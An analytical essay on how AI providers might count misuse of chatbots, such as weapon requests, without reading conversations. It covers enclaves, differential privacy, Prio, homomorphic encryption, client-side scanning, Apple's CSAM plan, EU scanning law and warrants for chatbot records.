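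### How Google turns recordings into totals

Google's Recorder app transcribes speech on Pixel phones. Its developers wanted to know whether people were recording reminders, notes to themselves or business meetings, which they couldn't learn from the number of recordings. A company would normally copy the transcripts to its servers and classify them there. Google instead uses enclaves to process a subset of transcripts from users who have switched on a setting called "Improve for everyone".

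The phone first fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in an enclave. The phone checks the service's attestation and log entry, then encrypts the transcript and attaches an access policy. The policy specifies which programs may process the transcript, in what order, and with what privacy settings, including how many times they may use it. The phone also checks that the policy is in the log.

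The phone may be offline by the time Google starts the analysis, so the key service checks the analysis programs instead. It gives a decryption key only to a program whose attestation matches the policy attached to the upload. The software that moves the encrypted files between machines never gets a key.

The key service also tracks which uploads Google has already used and limits their reuse, because anyone who could repeat the noisy calculation 100 times and average the results would cut the noise to a tenth. Google can't get around this limit by wiping the records, because the service keeps them in the same memory as the keys, so wiping them would also destroy the keys.

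Once a program has the key, a copy of Google's open model Gemma 3 4B, which has about four billion parameters, reads the transcript and picks a category for it. The program resets the model after each upload so that nothing carries over to the next person's transcript. Other programs then count the transcripts in each category and add the noise, and Google receives a chart of topics.

To choose the amount of noise, the system has to limit how many categories one upload can count towards. Google sets this limit automatically at about the 83rd percentile of the data, and Cheu and colleagues show why even that step needs noise. Suppose Google wants to know whether Alice's upload falls under "normal" alone or also under "embarrassing", and mixes it with 82 invented uploads that have one category and 17 that have two. The 83rd lowest of the 100 counts is 1 if Alice's upload has one category and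 2 if it has two, so an exact limit would reveal whether hers falls under "embarrassing".

Lagzdin and Ramage give a privacy parameter of $\varepsilon = 1$ per user for their example chart, so one user's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. But Cheu and colleagues explain that the system treats each upload separately, so the guarantee weakens for anyone who uploads more than once in the period, as it does with Urania.

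Finally, the key service erases its keys after a set time, which makes leftover encrypted files useless. Outsiders can't verify when this happens, because the service relies on Google's clock. Setting the clock far back would make new keys look expired, so phones would stop uploading, and setting it far ahead would make the service erase keys early. Google therefore has good reason to keep the clock accurate, but it could presumably keep old data readable by stopping the clock, if it were willing to give up new data.

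### What the guarantee depends on

The design treats Google as a possible attacker, which is unusual and commendable, but it assumes that the chip maker, AMD, is independent of Google and won't help it cheat. AMD could certify a fake chip that exposes everything, and the phone could not detect the fake.

Cheu and colleagues also acknowledge that the system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, which are indirect clues such as the length of an encrypted file, the time a program takes or the order in which it uses memory. Enclaves in general have a mixed record. Gascón and Raykova acknowledge in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026) that researchers regularly find new weaknesses in them. Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system before its launch and found 28 problems, eight of them serious (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*,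 2026).

These risks are probably tolerable for a monthly count. Most of the attacks would need a determined insider or access to the machines, and a successful attacker would get transcripts that an ordinary provider already holds unencrypted.

### From topics to dangerous requests

Google built this system to find out what people use a recording app for. With little change, it could be used for a different question, such as whether a text is a request for help with a pathogen, because the access policy fixes how the programs add up the answers but not the question the model answers about each upload. In *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, a talk at a USENIX conference in June 2026, Tandon described the system as "Any prompt in", with a noisy chart out.

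This flexibility is convenient for telemetry because a provider could add a category the day it learned of a new threat. It is less reassuring to people who worry that categories will multiply. They could verify from the log that Google releases only noisy totals, but not whether it was counting reminders or union meetings. A provider could also put the question in the policy if it accepted slower changes.

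Small counts could survive the noise. At $\varepsilon = 1$, with each upload counted in one category, the usual noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a true count of six would normally come out between 3 and 9. But this works only if the analyst lists the categories in advance. When the system discovers categories for itself, it has to withhold rare ones, since the mere appearance of a strange category could expose somebody. A common rule withholds any category whose noisy count is below

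$$1+\frac{\ln(1/2\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta$ at one in a million, the reporting threshold is about 14 cases, so a category with six would almost never appear. Tandon gives an encounter with aliens as an example of a category the system would withhold.

The classifier's false alarms are a much bigger problem than the noise, because nobody can open the flagged conversations to correct the total. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest that a second model inside the enclave could grade an AI feature's work. That model could presumably recheck flags as well, but no person could check its judgments on real cases.

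A four-billion-parameter model is also a weak judge of whether a virology question is dangerous. According to Tandon, Google's production system still used Gemma 3 4B in June 2026, ran on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, and handled up to roughly 100,000 inputs in a batch. A billion conversations would need 10,000 such batches. Using models with more than 20 billion parameters was still only planned, as was running the clustering step of a system like Urania in an enclave.

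Those limits will probably not last. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, ran a 32-billion-parameter model inside an enclave that included an Nvidia H100 AI chip and found negligible added delay. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced that Google Cloud was previewing enclaves with newer Nvidia chips and letting some customers have Intel, rather than Google, check the attestation.

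Recorder differs from a chatbot in two more ways that new chips won't change. Recorder's users chose to take part, but a count of attackers that relies on volunteers will miss most attackers. Recorder transcripts also otherwise stay on the phone, so the enclave keeps Google from seeing them. A normal chatbot's provider already has the plaintext on its ordinary servers in order to answer. If it copied the conversations into an enclave to count them, it could promise that the counting program leaked nothing, but it could still read the originals. The provider can count conversations without being able to read them only if the model that answers also runs where the provider can't look.

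### An enclave will release whatever its program releases

Suppose a provider seals the whole service, and its monthly total shows that six people sought serious help with a biological weapon. Under Google's design for Recorder, the provider could not trace that total to individuals, so it could do nothing about the six. Many people would find this intolerable, and engineers could change the design quite easily.

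Let $f(x_i)$ be 1 if the classifier flags conversation $x_i$, and let $a_i$ be the account it came from. The same enclave could run a program that releases either of these:

$$S = \sum_i f(x_i) + \text{noise} \qquad \text{or} \qquad L = \{a_i : f(x_i)=1\}$$

The provider learns almost nothing about any individual from $S$, whereas $L$ is a list of suspects. The processor would keep the conversations equally secret from administrators whichever program it ran, and would sign an equally valid attestation. Attestation proves which program is running, but it can't prove that users would want that program.

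OpenAI's Private Safety Processing already reports a category and severity for a particular customer while keeping the content from staff, so a sealed system that identifies accounts is plausible. A list of six accounts from a system that people otherwise can't look into may be a smaller intrusion than letting employees search everything, but it is no longer aggregate telemetry because it singles out individual customers.

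Users' protection therefore depends on the published policy and on who can change it. In Google's system, a policy change can't affect past uploads, because each upload stays tied to the policy that the phone attached to it. For future uploads, Google could write a new program and a new policy, add both to the log and update the app. Anyone who checked the log could see the change, but the log wouldn't give them a way to stop it. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that the company now runs some of its AI features on Google's machines, but that Apple devices still trust only software that Apple has approved.

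WhatsApp's Scam Alert feature, which Meta (2026) described in August alongside a limited test release, warns users about likely scam messages and counts the warnings. The classifier runs on the phone, and the phone sends only its own counts to an enclave, at random times and without a device identifier. Before sending anything, the phone checks the proposed noise level and minimum group size against limits built into the app, and it sends nothing if they are too weak. Of the systems companies have described so far, this is probably the closest to a privacy-preserving count of misuse.

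Meta still writes the app, so it could loosen those limits in an update. It would have to do so for everyone at once and in software that researchers can examine, which makes it harder to target one person. A stronger arrangement would require an outside body to approve any new kind of output, and phones would reject any policy that body hadn't signed. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, already signs each version of the Scam Alert model, but its signature confirms only that Meta registered the model publicly.

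### Do private chatbots allow a count at all?

Several companies now run AI models in sealed hardware so they can answer users without seeing the questions. They have different rules about what may leave that hardware.

Apple's system has the strictest limits on what data may be used for. In *Private Cloud Compute*, its 2024 description of the service behind its more demanding AI features, Apple promises to use personal data only to fulfil the user's request and to delete it afterwards. Engineers still need to know whether the servers work, so certain logs and measurements can leave them if Apple has specified these in advance and audited them. Adding a count of weapon requests would be technically simple, but it would break the promise about purpose because no user asks Apple to count such requests.

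Meta goes further in hiding classifications. Some models in Private Processing, the system behind WhatsApp's AI features, may classify what users send. Meta designed the system so that the company can't work out the result, even from the amount of traffic between programs. Numerical counters can leave the system after a review, and a counter of flags could leave the same way. But these counters have no added noise, so if one rose by one just after a request arrived, an observer could infer that the request had triggered it. For some features, Meta may also see the user's IP address. Meta keeps its models and their instructions private and publishes only their fingerprints, so outsiders could confirm that the classifier hadn't changed but couldn't tell what it looks for.

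In May 2026 Meta began to offer whole conversations with its AI on this system. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* promises that nobody, including Meta, can read an Incognito Chat. According to eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*, Meta still expects the AI to refuse harmful or illegal requests. The article also reports a warning from Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, about a lack of accountability for the AI's answers. If Meta keeps to its design, it won't learn from its safety classifiers how often the AI refuses requests. A monthly total of refusals, with noise added, would restore a little accountability with very little loss of privacy for users.

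Google's Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models in the cloud for phone features, would allow such totals. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the company may collect anonymous statistics through the same kind of system it uses for Recorder. Safety filters already examine the model's answers inside enclaves, partly to check them against Google's policies. To count misuse, Google would have to add a query to the statistics system, but it could do so without a new exception to its privacy promise.

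Users have to trust Google more in this case, because the model runs on Google's own AI chips. The security firm NCC Group spent 100 working days reviewing the service. In its summary report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". They consider this exception unavoidable for a company that designs the hardware, and I think their description fits every service in which a single company controls both the chips and the software.

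Confer is an AI assistant from the creator of the Signal messaging app. Goodin (2026), in *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*, describes it as open source, with conversations that its operator, hackers and the police can't read. Reporting a total number of risky conversations wouldn't contradict that, since the total wouldn't include the conversations themselves, but people who choose Confer would probably object to a classifier inspecting their conversations to produce it.

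Anthropic has also published a paper on confidential inference, the general name for running models this way. If its main products ever used it, Anthropic would have to completely change how it reviews flagged conversations.

### Adding up numbers that no one can read

Cryptography can protect the records without special hardware, as long as the calculation is simple. Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh designed a system called Prio, published in 2017, in which phones split their data between two or more servers. Suppose a phone holds a label $x$, which is 1 for a flagged conversation and 0 otherwise. It picks a random number $s$ between 0 and $p-1$, where $p$ is a large prime, and sends

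$$s \text{ to server A} \qquad \text{and} \qquad x-s \pmod p \text{ to server B}$$

With $p = 101$, a phone with the label 1 might send 64 to A and 38 to B. Each number looks random on its own, but they add up to 102, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101. Each server adds up all the numbers it receives. When the two servers combine their sums, the random parts cancel, leaving the total number of flags.

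A malicious user could send 1,000 instead of 0 or 1, so Prio requires each phone to attach a proof that its number is valid. The servers can check this proof without learning the number, but they can't check whether the number is true. Someone who has modified the software can ask about nerve agents and still send a valid 0.

Prio's privacy depends on its server operators not sharing what they receive. If an AI company ran one server and a charity ran the other, users would be safe from such sharing as long as either was honest. But an attacker can learn a person's label even if the servers don't collude, by submitting 999 fake labels alongside the real one and subtracting the fakes from the total. Cheu and colleagues note that later systems of this kind add noise to counter such attacks.

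Google has since combined encryption with enclaves. Gascón and Raykova describe a protocol in which each phone sends a single encrypted message. The server can add the messages while they are encrypted, but it can't decrypt them separately. Small groups of phones hold the pieces needed to decrypt the noisy total. Someone who broke into the enclave would still find no individual's number. Google plans to use this to learn how well the classifiers work in SafetyCore, the Android service that supports warnings about unwanted content.

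All these methods count existing labels. Producing the labels is the harder step, and it requires reading the conversation. For an AI chatbot, that happens either on the provider's computer, which leaves the provider with the plaintext, or on the user's own device.

### Classifying text that stays encrypted

Fully homomorphic encryption could in theory do the reading as well. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer. Writing $E$ for encryption, the two basic operations are

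$$E(a)\oplus E(b)=E(a+b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad E(a)\otimes E(b)=E(a\times b)$$

A language model consists mostly of additions and multiplications, which can also approximate its other operations. So a server could run the classifier on the encrypted text $E(x)$ and produce the encrypted label $E(f(x))$ without holding either in readable form, and nobody would need to trust a chip maker.

Computing on encrypted data is slow because every operation adds a little error to the encrypted numbers, and the computer has to keep refreshing them before the error makes the answer unusable. In November 2025, Anderson and colleagues judged the best methods to be many orders of magnitude too slow for AI models. They also ruled out, for now, dividing the model's work between several companies in the style of Prio. Biderman and colleagues had similarly found in May that other privacy techniques either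 made the answers worse or were several orders of magnitude slower.

In 2025, Jungho Moon and colleagues presented THOR, a system for running language models on encrypted text. It took about ten minutes on one graphics processor to run BERT-base, a 2018 model with 110 million parameters, on a short encrypted text. Without encryption, that takes a few thousandths of a second. Gemma 3 4B, a small model by current standards, has about 36 times as many parameters as BERT-base.

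This is impractical for generating a chatbot's answers but feasible, though expensive, for computing a statistic. A provider with 1,000 processors could classify a million short texts at THOR's speed in about a week. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, that would cost about $330,000, compared with less than $500 for Clio to process a million unencrypted conversations. A sample of that size would be large enough for common kinds of misuse but, as with ordinary sampling, far too small for the rarest.

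Somebody would also have to decrypt the result. If each user held their own key, each would receive their own label, and an attacker would be unlikely to pass it on. The parties would have to share a key and agree to decrypt only the sum. Unless the chatbot itself ran under encryption or in an enclave, the provider would have the plaintext anyway. If the chatbot already runs in an enclave, it makes more sense to count there too.

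### Who users still have to trust

| Design | Where software reads the conversation | Whom users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Google's system for Recorder | Enclave | AMD, and whoever watches the log for changes |
| Private AI Compute | Enclaves and Google's AI chips | Google as an organisation |
| Private Cloud Compute | Apple's servers, or sealed machines at Google | Apple, plus the other chip makers on Google's machines |
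| Private Processing | Enclave | AMD and Nvidia, and Meta for the models it keeps private |
| Prio | Wherever software makes the label | At least one of the server operators |
| Homomorphic encryption | Nowhere in readable form outside the user's device | Whoever controls the key to the total |

A classifier in an enclave still inspects content, because sealing the machine doesn't change the purpose of the reading. The objection from contextual integrity still applies, but it is weaker because no employee or other system receives the words or the label.

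The objection about unused power loses more of its strength. A provider that seals both the chatbot and the count can read conversations only by changing the software in public or breaking into its own hardware. Posner's defence of machine reading was strongest for a program that adds 0 or 1 to a counter and discards the rest, and an enclave lets users check that this is the program that is running.

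Homomorphic encryption is the hardest case to classify. The computer classifies the user's words as dangerous or not without ever decrypting them. I would count this as inspection, because the result depends on what the user said and serves someone else's purpose. But if nobody ever decrypts anything except a national total, it is difficult to say what the user has lost.

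## Classifying conversations on the user's own device

Enclaves and encrypted calculations protect text after it leaves the user's phone. Another option is to run the classifier on the phone itself. The classifier checks whether the user is seeking help with, say, a pathogen, and the phone reports only "yes" or "no". Since a plain "yes" would be an accusation, the phone sometimes flips its answer at random. Nobody can tell whether a particular report is true, but across millions of phones the number of flipped answers is predictable enough to correct the total.

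This is still content inspection, and when the results go to someone else, people usually call it client-side scanning.

### The cost of random answers

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed this method, randomised response, in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. Suppose that $n$ users each have a true label, which is 1 if the classifier flagged any of their conversations this month and 0 otherwise. Each phone reports the true label with probability $p$ and the opposite with probability $q = 1-p$. Under differential privacy, neither report may be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely under one label as under the other. Setting $p/q = e^{\varepsilon}$ gives

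$$p=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad q=\frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$, about 27% of phones report the opposite of the truth. If $T$ users really have the label 1, the expected number of "yes" reports is $Tp + (n-T)q$. An analyst who receives $Y$ of them can therefore estimate $T$ as

$$\hat{T}=\frac{Y-nq}{p-q}$$

Each report has variance $pq$, whichever label is true, so $n$ independent reports have variance $npq$. Taking the square root and dividing by $p-q$ gives the standard error of the estimate:

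$$\frac{\sqrt{npq}}{p-q}=\sqrt{n}\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon/2}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

For 100 million users and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is $10{,}000 \times 0.96$, or about 9,600 people.

A trusted central counter is far more accurate. It computes $T$ exactly and adds Laplace noise with scale $1/\varepsilon$. That noise has variance $2/\varepsilon^2$, so the standard error is $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, or about 1.4 people, however many users there are. Withholding the true labels from the provider makes the standard error nearly 7,000 times larger. This factor grows with the square root of the number of users, because every phone adds its own noise.

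The noise is tolerable for common categories. If 0.15% of 100 million users show signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI estimated for its weekly users, the total is 150,000 and the standard error is about 6% of that. But if 1,000 users seek serious help with a weapon, the estimate could easily be 15,000 or minus 10,000, and even a tenfold rise would be indistinguishable from the noise.

The provider can reduce the error by raising $\varepsilon$, but each "yes" then reveals more. The last column of this table assumes that 1,000 of the 100 million users are really in the category.

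| $\varepsilon$ | Chance that a phone flips its answer | Standard error, randomised response | Standard error, trusted counter | Share of "yes" reports that are true |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 27% | 9,600 | 1.4 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 2,300 | 0.47 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 830 | 0.28 | 0.15% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 67 | 0.14 | 18% |

At $\varepsilon = 10$ the count becomes useful, but only about 5,500 phones report "yes", and nearly one in five of those reports is true, so a provider that can link reports to accounts has a list of suspects.

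Repeated reports also weaken the protection. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a phone whose user is in the category every month is $e^{12}$ (about 163,000) times as likely to report "yes" twelve months in a row as a phone whose user never is.

Systems such as Prio avoid most of this error by adding noise only to the total, but their users have to trust at least one server operator. The error of 9,600 applies when users trust nobody.

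### Apple's plan for photographs

The best-known attempt to classify content on people's phones was Apple's plan, announced in August 2021, to have iPhones check photos against a list of known child sexual abuse images before uploading them to iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple wanted to find the people who had such images while learning nothing about everyone else. The plan did not involve AI chatbots or collecting totals.

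The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo with a program called NeuralHash, which was meant to give the same result even if someone resized or compressed the picture. It would compare the fingerprint with an encrypted copy of the list using private set intersection, a technique for finding the items that two lists share without revealing the rest. The phone couldn't determine whether there was a match. It would upload each photo with a "safety voucher", which contained a small copy of the picture inside two layers of encryption.

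Apple's server could open the outer layer only if the photo matched the list. The inner layer needed a key $k$, different for each account, which the phone hid in a polynomial with random coefficients:

$$P(z)=k+a_1z+a_2z^2+\dots+a_{29}z^{29}$$

Each matching voucher gave the server one point on this curve. Thirty points determine a polynomial of degree 29, so after 30 matches the server could work out $P(0)$, which is $k$, and open the matching pictures. With 29 points, every possible key fits equally well. *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2021) describes this threshold as the new feature of Apple's protocol. Phones would also upload some fake matches, so that Apple couldn't tell how many real matches an account had until it reached the threshold.

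MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported that Apple expected to start with a threshold of 30 matches, after which its staff would review the pictures. If they confirmed the match, Apple would notify the authorities. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* quotes Apple as promising that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would never exceed one in a trillion, and as saying that the threshold of 30 included "a drastic safety margin". A rough calculation supports this. If one innocent photo in a million matches by accident, someone with 100,000 photos has about a 10% chance of at least one false match. If the accidents are independent, the chance of eight or more is below one in a trillion.

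Critics mostly accepted the mathematics, but security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that governments would use the system for mass surveillance. The threshold protected people with few matches but did not restrict which images went on the list. Apple planned to use only images that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied. This would have made tampering harder, but users would have had to trust those organisations. Within weeks, researchers extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced unrelated images with identical fingerprints. Apple replied that its server would run a second, secret check on any match.

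Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It explained why in an August 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group. Apple wrote that scanning everyone's private photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit, and that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance and to demands for searches of encrypted messages. Critics had raised largely the same objections two years earlier.

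### Whether it matters that the scanner is on the phone

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest version of those objections. Supporters of client-side scanning present it as a compromise, because little or nothing leaves the phone unless the scanner finds something. Abelson and colleagues reply that running the scanner on the phone "is not, as its proponents claim, a security feature". A scanner on the phone can reach notes, messages and photos that their owner never sent to anyone, whereas a company that scans its own servers sees what people chose to store there. Whoever controls the scanner's list also decides what it looks for.

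They also argue that the scanner would be a poor tool for the police. Anyone who owns a phone can take the program apart and learn how to alter forbidden images so that the scanner misses them, or make innocent pictures that trigger it. The list of forbidden images can also be extended from child abuse to political leaflets without the phone's owner noticing.

The best reply comes from Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then technical directors at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ and its cyber security centre. In *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), they insist that "details matter" and that generalities will almost certainly lead to the wrong outcome. They distinguish several kinds of abuse, from adults trading known images to an adult grooming a child, and consider different tools for each. For example, several independent child-protection groups could approve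 the list of known images, and cryptography could let outsiders check that every phone had the same list. Levy and Robinson found no reason why client-side scanning couldn't be safe in many of these situations, though they accept that it needs more work.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-safety charity that compiles lists of abuse images, makes a narrower case, according to heise online's *Missing Link*. It wants phones to check files against such lists before encrypting them, and calls this upload prevention. heise replies that this is client-side scanning under another name. But the two differ if the phone only blocks the upload without reporting it to anyone, because a false match then leads to a failed upload instead of a police inquiry.

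Levy and Robinson are right that the design matters, and Abelson and colleagues are right that a company can change the design later. Noisy totals would reduce the danger, but a software update could remove the noise. A government that secretly added political leaflets to Apple's list could have found the people who kept them. If the system used randomised response at $\varepsilon = 1$, the government would instead learn roughly how many such people there were.

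### The European Union's scanning rules

European politicians have argued about client-side scanning since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse that opponents call Chat Control. The first draft provided for scanning end-to-end encrypted messages on people's devices. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) recounts that Parliament and later the member states rejected this. In late 2025 the governments also dropped mandatory scanning of private messages but kept voluntary scanning, according to Digital Watch's *EU states strike deal on chat-scanning law*.

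Voluntary scanning needs a legal exemption because EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of messages between people. Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the last exemption (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026), and it lapsed on 3 April 2026. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would keep scanning (Agence Europe, *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation*).

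Parliament voted on a replacement in July. Members favoured rejecting it by 314 to 276, but rejection at that stage needed an absolute majority of 360, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). Parliament amended it to exclude encrypted messages, and the member states adopted the amended version on 23 July. It applies until 3 April 2028.

The final text published by the Council of the EU excludes communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" matter because client-side scanning reads a message before the phone encrypts it. The Council's *Voting result* (2026) shows that France accepted the law but complained that the wording was "very broad".

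For unencrypted messages, the law allows software to scan text only if it cannot "deduce the substance of the content" and can detect only patterns that point to child sexual abuse. A language model that judges whether someone wants help with a pathogen would have great difficulty meeting a similar test because it has to work out what the person is asking. The law also requires a person to confirm any newly discovered image or suspected grooming before the company reports it.

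Every year, companies that scan must publish how much data they processed, how many cases they found and how often their software was wrong. AI providers don't yet publish aggregate reports with error rates for weapons or hacking. Such reporting still depends on inspection. The law's recitals, which Europalov's *Europaparlaments- og rådsforordning (EU) 2026/1881* (2026) reproduces, describe voluntary scanning as an interference with the privacy rights "of all users", including those whom the software doesn't flag. The law permits this interference because of the scanning's purpose and the conditions attached. It covers services that carry messages between people, so it probably doesn't apply to a conversation with a chatbot.

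Negotiators haven't finished the permanent regulation. A sixth round of talks in late September ended without agreement on private chats, according to Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, reports that encrypted content was provisionally out of scope in late November. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wanted searches for known images only, aimed at specific users and approved in advance.

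Days later, the exclusion of encrypted messages was in doubt again. A document leaked on 1 December showed that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, had proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026). Nearly 600 scientists had signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a page by a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law. The next round of talks is due on 8 December, and if it fails, the interim rules continue.

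### What carries over to AI conversations

Apple's scanner compared photos with a list of known images, and a person could check a match by looking at the two pictures. A classifier for dangerous requests has no such list. Apple's threshold of 30 matches doesn't transfer well either. It makes sense for someone who collects images, but a single conversation about culturing a pathogen could matter on its own. Apple's calculation also depended on accidental matches being more or less independent, whereas false alarms about text cluster. A virologist might set off 30 in a week.

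Apple could keep its list secret from the phone by encrypting it, but a language classifier would have to run on the phone in usable form. An attacker could copy the classifier and try different wordings offline until one passed. A provider that runs its classifier in the cloud might notice the failed attempts.

Phones also limit the size of the model. A phone can't comfortably run anything much larger than Gemma 3 4B, the small model in Google's enclaves. Suppose that the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations and that each user has 30 conversations a month. If the mistakes are independent, the share of innocent users with at least one false flag is

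$$1-0.999^{30}\approx 3\%$$

Out of 100 million users, that is 3 million people, while the random answers add a standard error of 9,600. As with enclaves, nobody could open the flagged conversations to correct the total.

Users control their phones, so, as with Prio, a modified app could always report "no". In the formula for $\hat{T}$, an honest user in the category adds 1 to the estimate on average, and one whose phone always reports "no" subtracts 0.58. A phone that always reports "yes" adds 1.58, so someone with 10,000 fake accounts could inflate the estimate by nearly 16,000 dangerous users. Phone makers can certify that an app is unmodified, which would stop casual tampering. But many AI agents run on servers and reach the model through software that the customer wrote, so they never use the provider's app.

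With an ordinary cloud chatbot, classifying conversations on the phone also hides nothing from the provider, which receives the prompt anyway. If the model runs in an enclave, a user who trusts the enclave with a whole conversation has little reason not to trust it with a label as well. The enclave can then count the flags with a standard error of 1.4 instead of 9,600.

When a model runs entirely on the user's device, its maker currently learns nothing about the conversations, so a classifier that reports outward would create the kind of access that Abelson and colleagues object to. It would also monitor the models least useful to a serious attacker, who would prefer a large one. A user who has downloaded an open model can leave the classifier out.

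### How Apple counts uses of its own AI

Apple already collects noisy reports from phones about Apple Intelligence, its AI features. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes the methods. To find out what people request in Genmoji, which makes custom emoji, Apple polls the devices of users who share analytics to check whether a particular phrase has appeared on them. Each device adds random noise to its response, and Apple doesn't link responses to devices. Apple can detect only phrases that many hundreds of people use.

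For longer text, such as emails, Apple writes artificial messages and sends their embeddings to participating phones. Each phone compares them with a few of its user's recent emails, then reports which artificial message is closest, again with noise added. Apple learns which artificial messages most resemble real emails without receiving any real ones, and can use those selected most often to test and improve its models.

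A provider could adapt this method to measure risk by inventing dangerous requests and having phones check whether their users had written anything similar. It would work for something as common as phishing emails, but it would miss a phrase that only six people use, and the volunteers would again include few attackers. Apple also uses its statistics to improve a product for the people who contribute data, which makes it easier to ask for their consent.

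*How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) proposes stricter rules for AI features in encrypted messaging apps. The AI should run on the user's device whenever possible. If the content has to go elsewhere, no third party should be able to see it, and the system should use it only to fulfil that user's requests. The features should also be off until the user opts in. Even a noisy total would be hard to reconcile with the spirit of these rules, or with Apple's promise for Private Cloud Compute. In a messaging app, though, the endpoints are the people writing to each other and the company is an outsider, whereas the provider of a cloud chatbot is normally one of the endpoints.

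### Warning only the user

The same classifier is much less intrusive if it alerts only the user. Apple's Communication Safety feature, for example, checks on the device for nude images that a child receives or is about to send, and warns the child. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) reproduces a comment that contrasts this feature with Chat Control, which is supposed to catch adults. Levy and Robinson suggest a similar approach to grooming, in which a language model on the child's phone warns the child and encourages them to report the conversation themselves.

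*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of warning for AI chatbots. Its browser extension checks each exchange for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery, invented facts and the misuse of biology, and shows the user a small notice. In a two-week trial with 45 frequent chatbot users, nearly all reported being more aware of the risks, but their behaviour didn't clearly change.

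The extension shows its notice only on the user's screen, but it sends the latest exchange and some of the earlier conversation through a relay to an outside language model for inspection. By default, that model comes from a different company than the chatbot, so users share their conversations with a second AI provider to get warnings about the first. A model running on the user's own computer would avoid this but would probably make more mistakes.

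A classifier that warns only the user produces no telemetry. WhatsApp's Scam Alert combines a warning with a noisy count, and its users have a good reason to leave it on because they are the scammers' targets. Someone asking a chatbot for help with a weapon has an incentive to turn a similar classifier off.

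## Whether aggregation keeps the state out

People who prefer totals to identifiers are right that a report of totals gives a government no names to misuse, as long as the provider rounds small numbers or adds noise to them. An official who learns that 4,000 conversations last month sought help with breaking into networks can't tell from the report whom to investigate. But an ordinary provider computes the total from conversations it can read and often keeps, along with labels showing which accounts it flagged. Publishing a total doesn't remove those records, and governments and courts already have several ways to get them.

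### Warrants and subpoenas

In 2025 an undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, was chatting online with the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material, whom the agent knew only by a username. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of the exchanges, including a prompt about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. That September, prosecutors obtained a warrant that specified the user by the prompt, its approximate date and ChatGPT's replies, and ordered OpenAI to provide the names, IP addresses and other details associated with the account (Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, 2026). OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet (Pfefferkorn, *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, 2025).

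Investigators seeking a warrant usually start with a suspect and ask for that person's records, but here they started with a conversation and asked who had written it. Pfefferkorn thinks the warrant was narrow enough, because it described one user's unusual exchanges, but expects broader "reverse prompt warrants" for the identity of everyone who asked about a subject. If a provider counts flagged users, it has a table that would make such demands much easier to write and to answer. Investigators could ask for every account that the classifier marked for biological weapons in March, without having to guess how people worded their prompts. No such demand has become public, and it would conflict with OpenAI's rule that government requests must "unambiguously identify" the accounts concerned, but a court could order OpenAI to comply anyway.

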